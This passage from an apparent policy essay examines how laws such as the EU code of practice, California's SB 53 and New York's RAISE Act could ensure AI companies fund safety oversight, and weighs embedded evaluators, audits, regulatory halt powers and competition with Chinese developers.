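A law can require a company to fund oversight, to publish what it does, or to let someone audit it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring funding. Under Measure 8.2, the management of each company that signs must oversee the allocation of suitable resources, including staff, money, access to information and compute, to the people responsible for managing severe risks.

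The measure ties resources to the risks from a company's models rather than setting figures. If the models became more dangerous while the safety team stayed the same size, the company could have trouble arguing that the team's resources were still appropriate. This makes the measure better suited to changing systems than a fixed number would be. But the code is formally voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, though companies that sign can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce severe risks and provide adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify how many people or chips that should take.

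California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, if they change it materially, publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, and must not make materially false statements about following the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and, according to Lawfare, a similar revenue threshold.

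Neither state sets a minimum budget. If a company wrote in its California framework that at least 40 people would review each frontier model, it couldn't secretly use 20 and claim to be following the framework, but it could change the number to 20 and publish a reason. A written pledge therefore has some force under the law, which gives companies a reason to leave numbers out. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he fears that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

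Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law go further than both states by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Amodei's essay of November 2026 adds mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. These proposals would require companies to publish reports and accept audits. None of the five principles in Amodei's essay requires companies to fund oversight, but a company that must finish an audited risk assessment before it starts training will have to pay for that work.

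An audit can show that a company has cut its review team, but unless the law attaches consequences to that finding, the company can publish it and carry on. A duty to fund oversight isn't enough either, because a company can spend the required amount on work that finds nothing. To protect the budget, a regulator would need to set a minimum budget that rises with risk, have an auditor check it, and have the power to delay training when the company falls short.

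### What embedded evaluators could verify

Embedded evaluators are better placed than an annual auditor to notice a cut, because they are inside the company when it happens. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's rules cover a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

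With enough access, evaluators could compare a company's claims about its oversight budget with its records. They could look up how many people were on duty to answer alerts, how long flagged transcripts waited for review, which requests for safety compute managers refused, and whether a test finished before the launch it was supposed to inform. They could also ask engineers whether anyone had told them to hurry. Few of these facts appear in published safety reports.

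Evaluators wouldn't need a large team to check how a company labels its work. If 5% of the jobs in a log of safety research were really capability research, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^60, or roughly 5%. This works only if the log is complete and the evaluators understand the jobs well enough to recognise a false label. They would have no way to find a job on chips that the company had left out of the log.

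Evaluators also depend on the company for access. If their findings embarrass the company, it can narrow their access or choose another evaluator next year. As Mowshowitz reported, the companies are not giving the full access they promised. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September encourages similar arrangements, but Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court. If the law gave evaluators access and a regulator chose or licensed them, a company could not remove them for finding a problem.

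### Incumbents and regulators

Le Pogam, the startup founder who objected to giving regulators the power to halt AI, also argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut others out. Tech Trenches makes a similar point about Amodei's proposals. Anthropic has just raised $81 billion, so it can afford government tests and evaluators and withstand a long wait, while a company still trying to reach the frontier would face the same demands with far less money. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% at one with $500 million.

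California and New York exempt smaller companies to spare them the extra work, though Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether the exemption does so. An exemption based on revenue also excludes a well-funded laboratory that has a dangerous model but few customers from the rules. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would target the danger better, but someone would have to measure them. The state could also pay for part of the testing so that a small developer doesn't need its own large compliance department.

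Mistral, which received the lowest grade in the *AI Safety Index*, objected that it is itself a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. It told Axios that openly published models check that power. Open models let more people look for flaws, but their developer can't recall them for repairs.

Officials may also misuse their power or make bad decisions. Lifland accepts that there are "many huge problems" with letting a government block models, but thinks it is better than relying on companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. A law can reduce the risk by requiring officials to publish their reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals. Amodei also wants a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

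A power to halt models would be useless for protecting oversight if it had too many restrictions. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in October. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Dismissing half of a company's safety reviewers would almost never meet that test, because the danger from a missed flaw may not appear for months. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation, though an Anthropic employee said the company would revise that part. A regulator with a narrower power, such as ordering a company to finish a missing check before it continues, could act much earlier and would have less power to abuse.

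Stricter rules in the United States could also help Chinese developers catch up, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It also predicts that longer testing before release would shrink the lead only slightly or even widen it, because Chinese companies would wait longer for new models to learn from.
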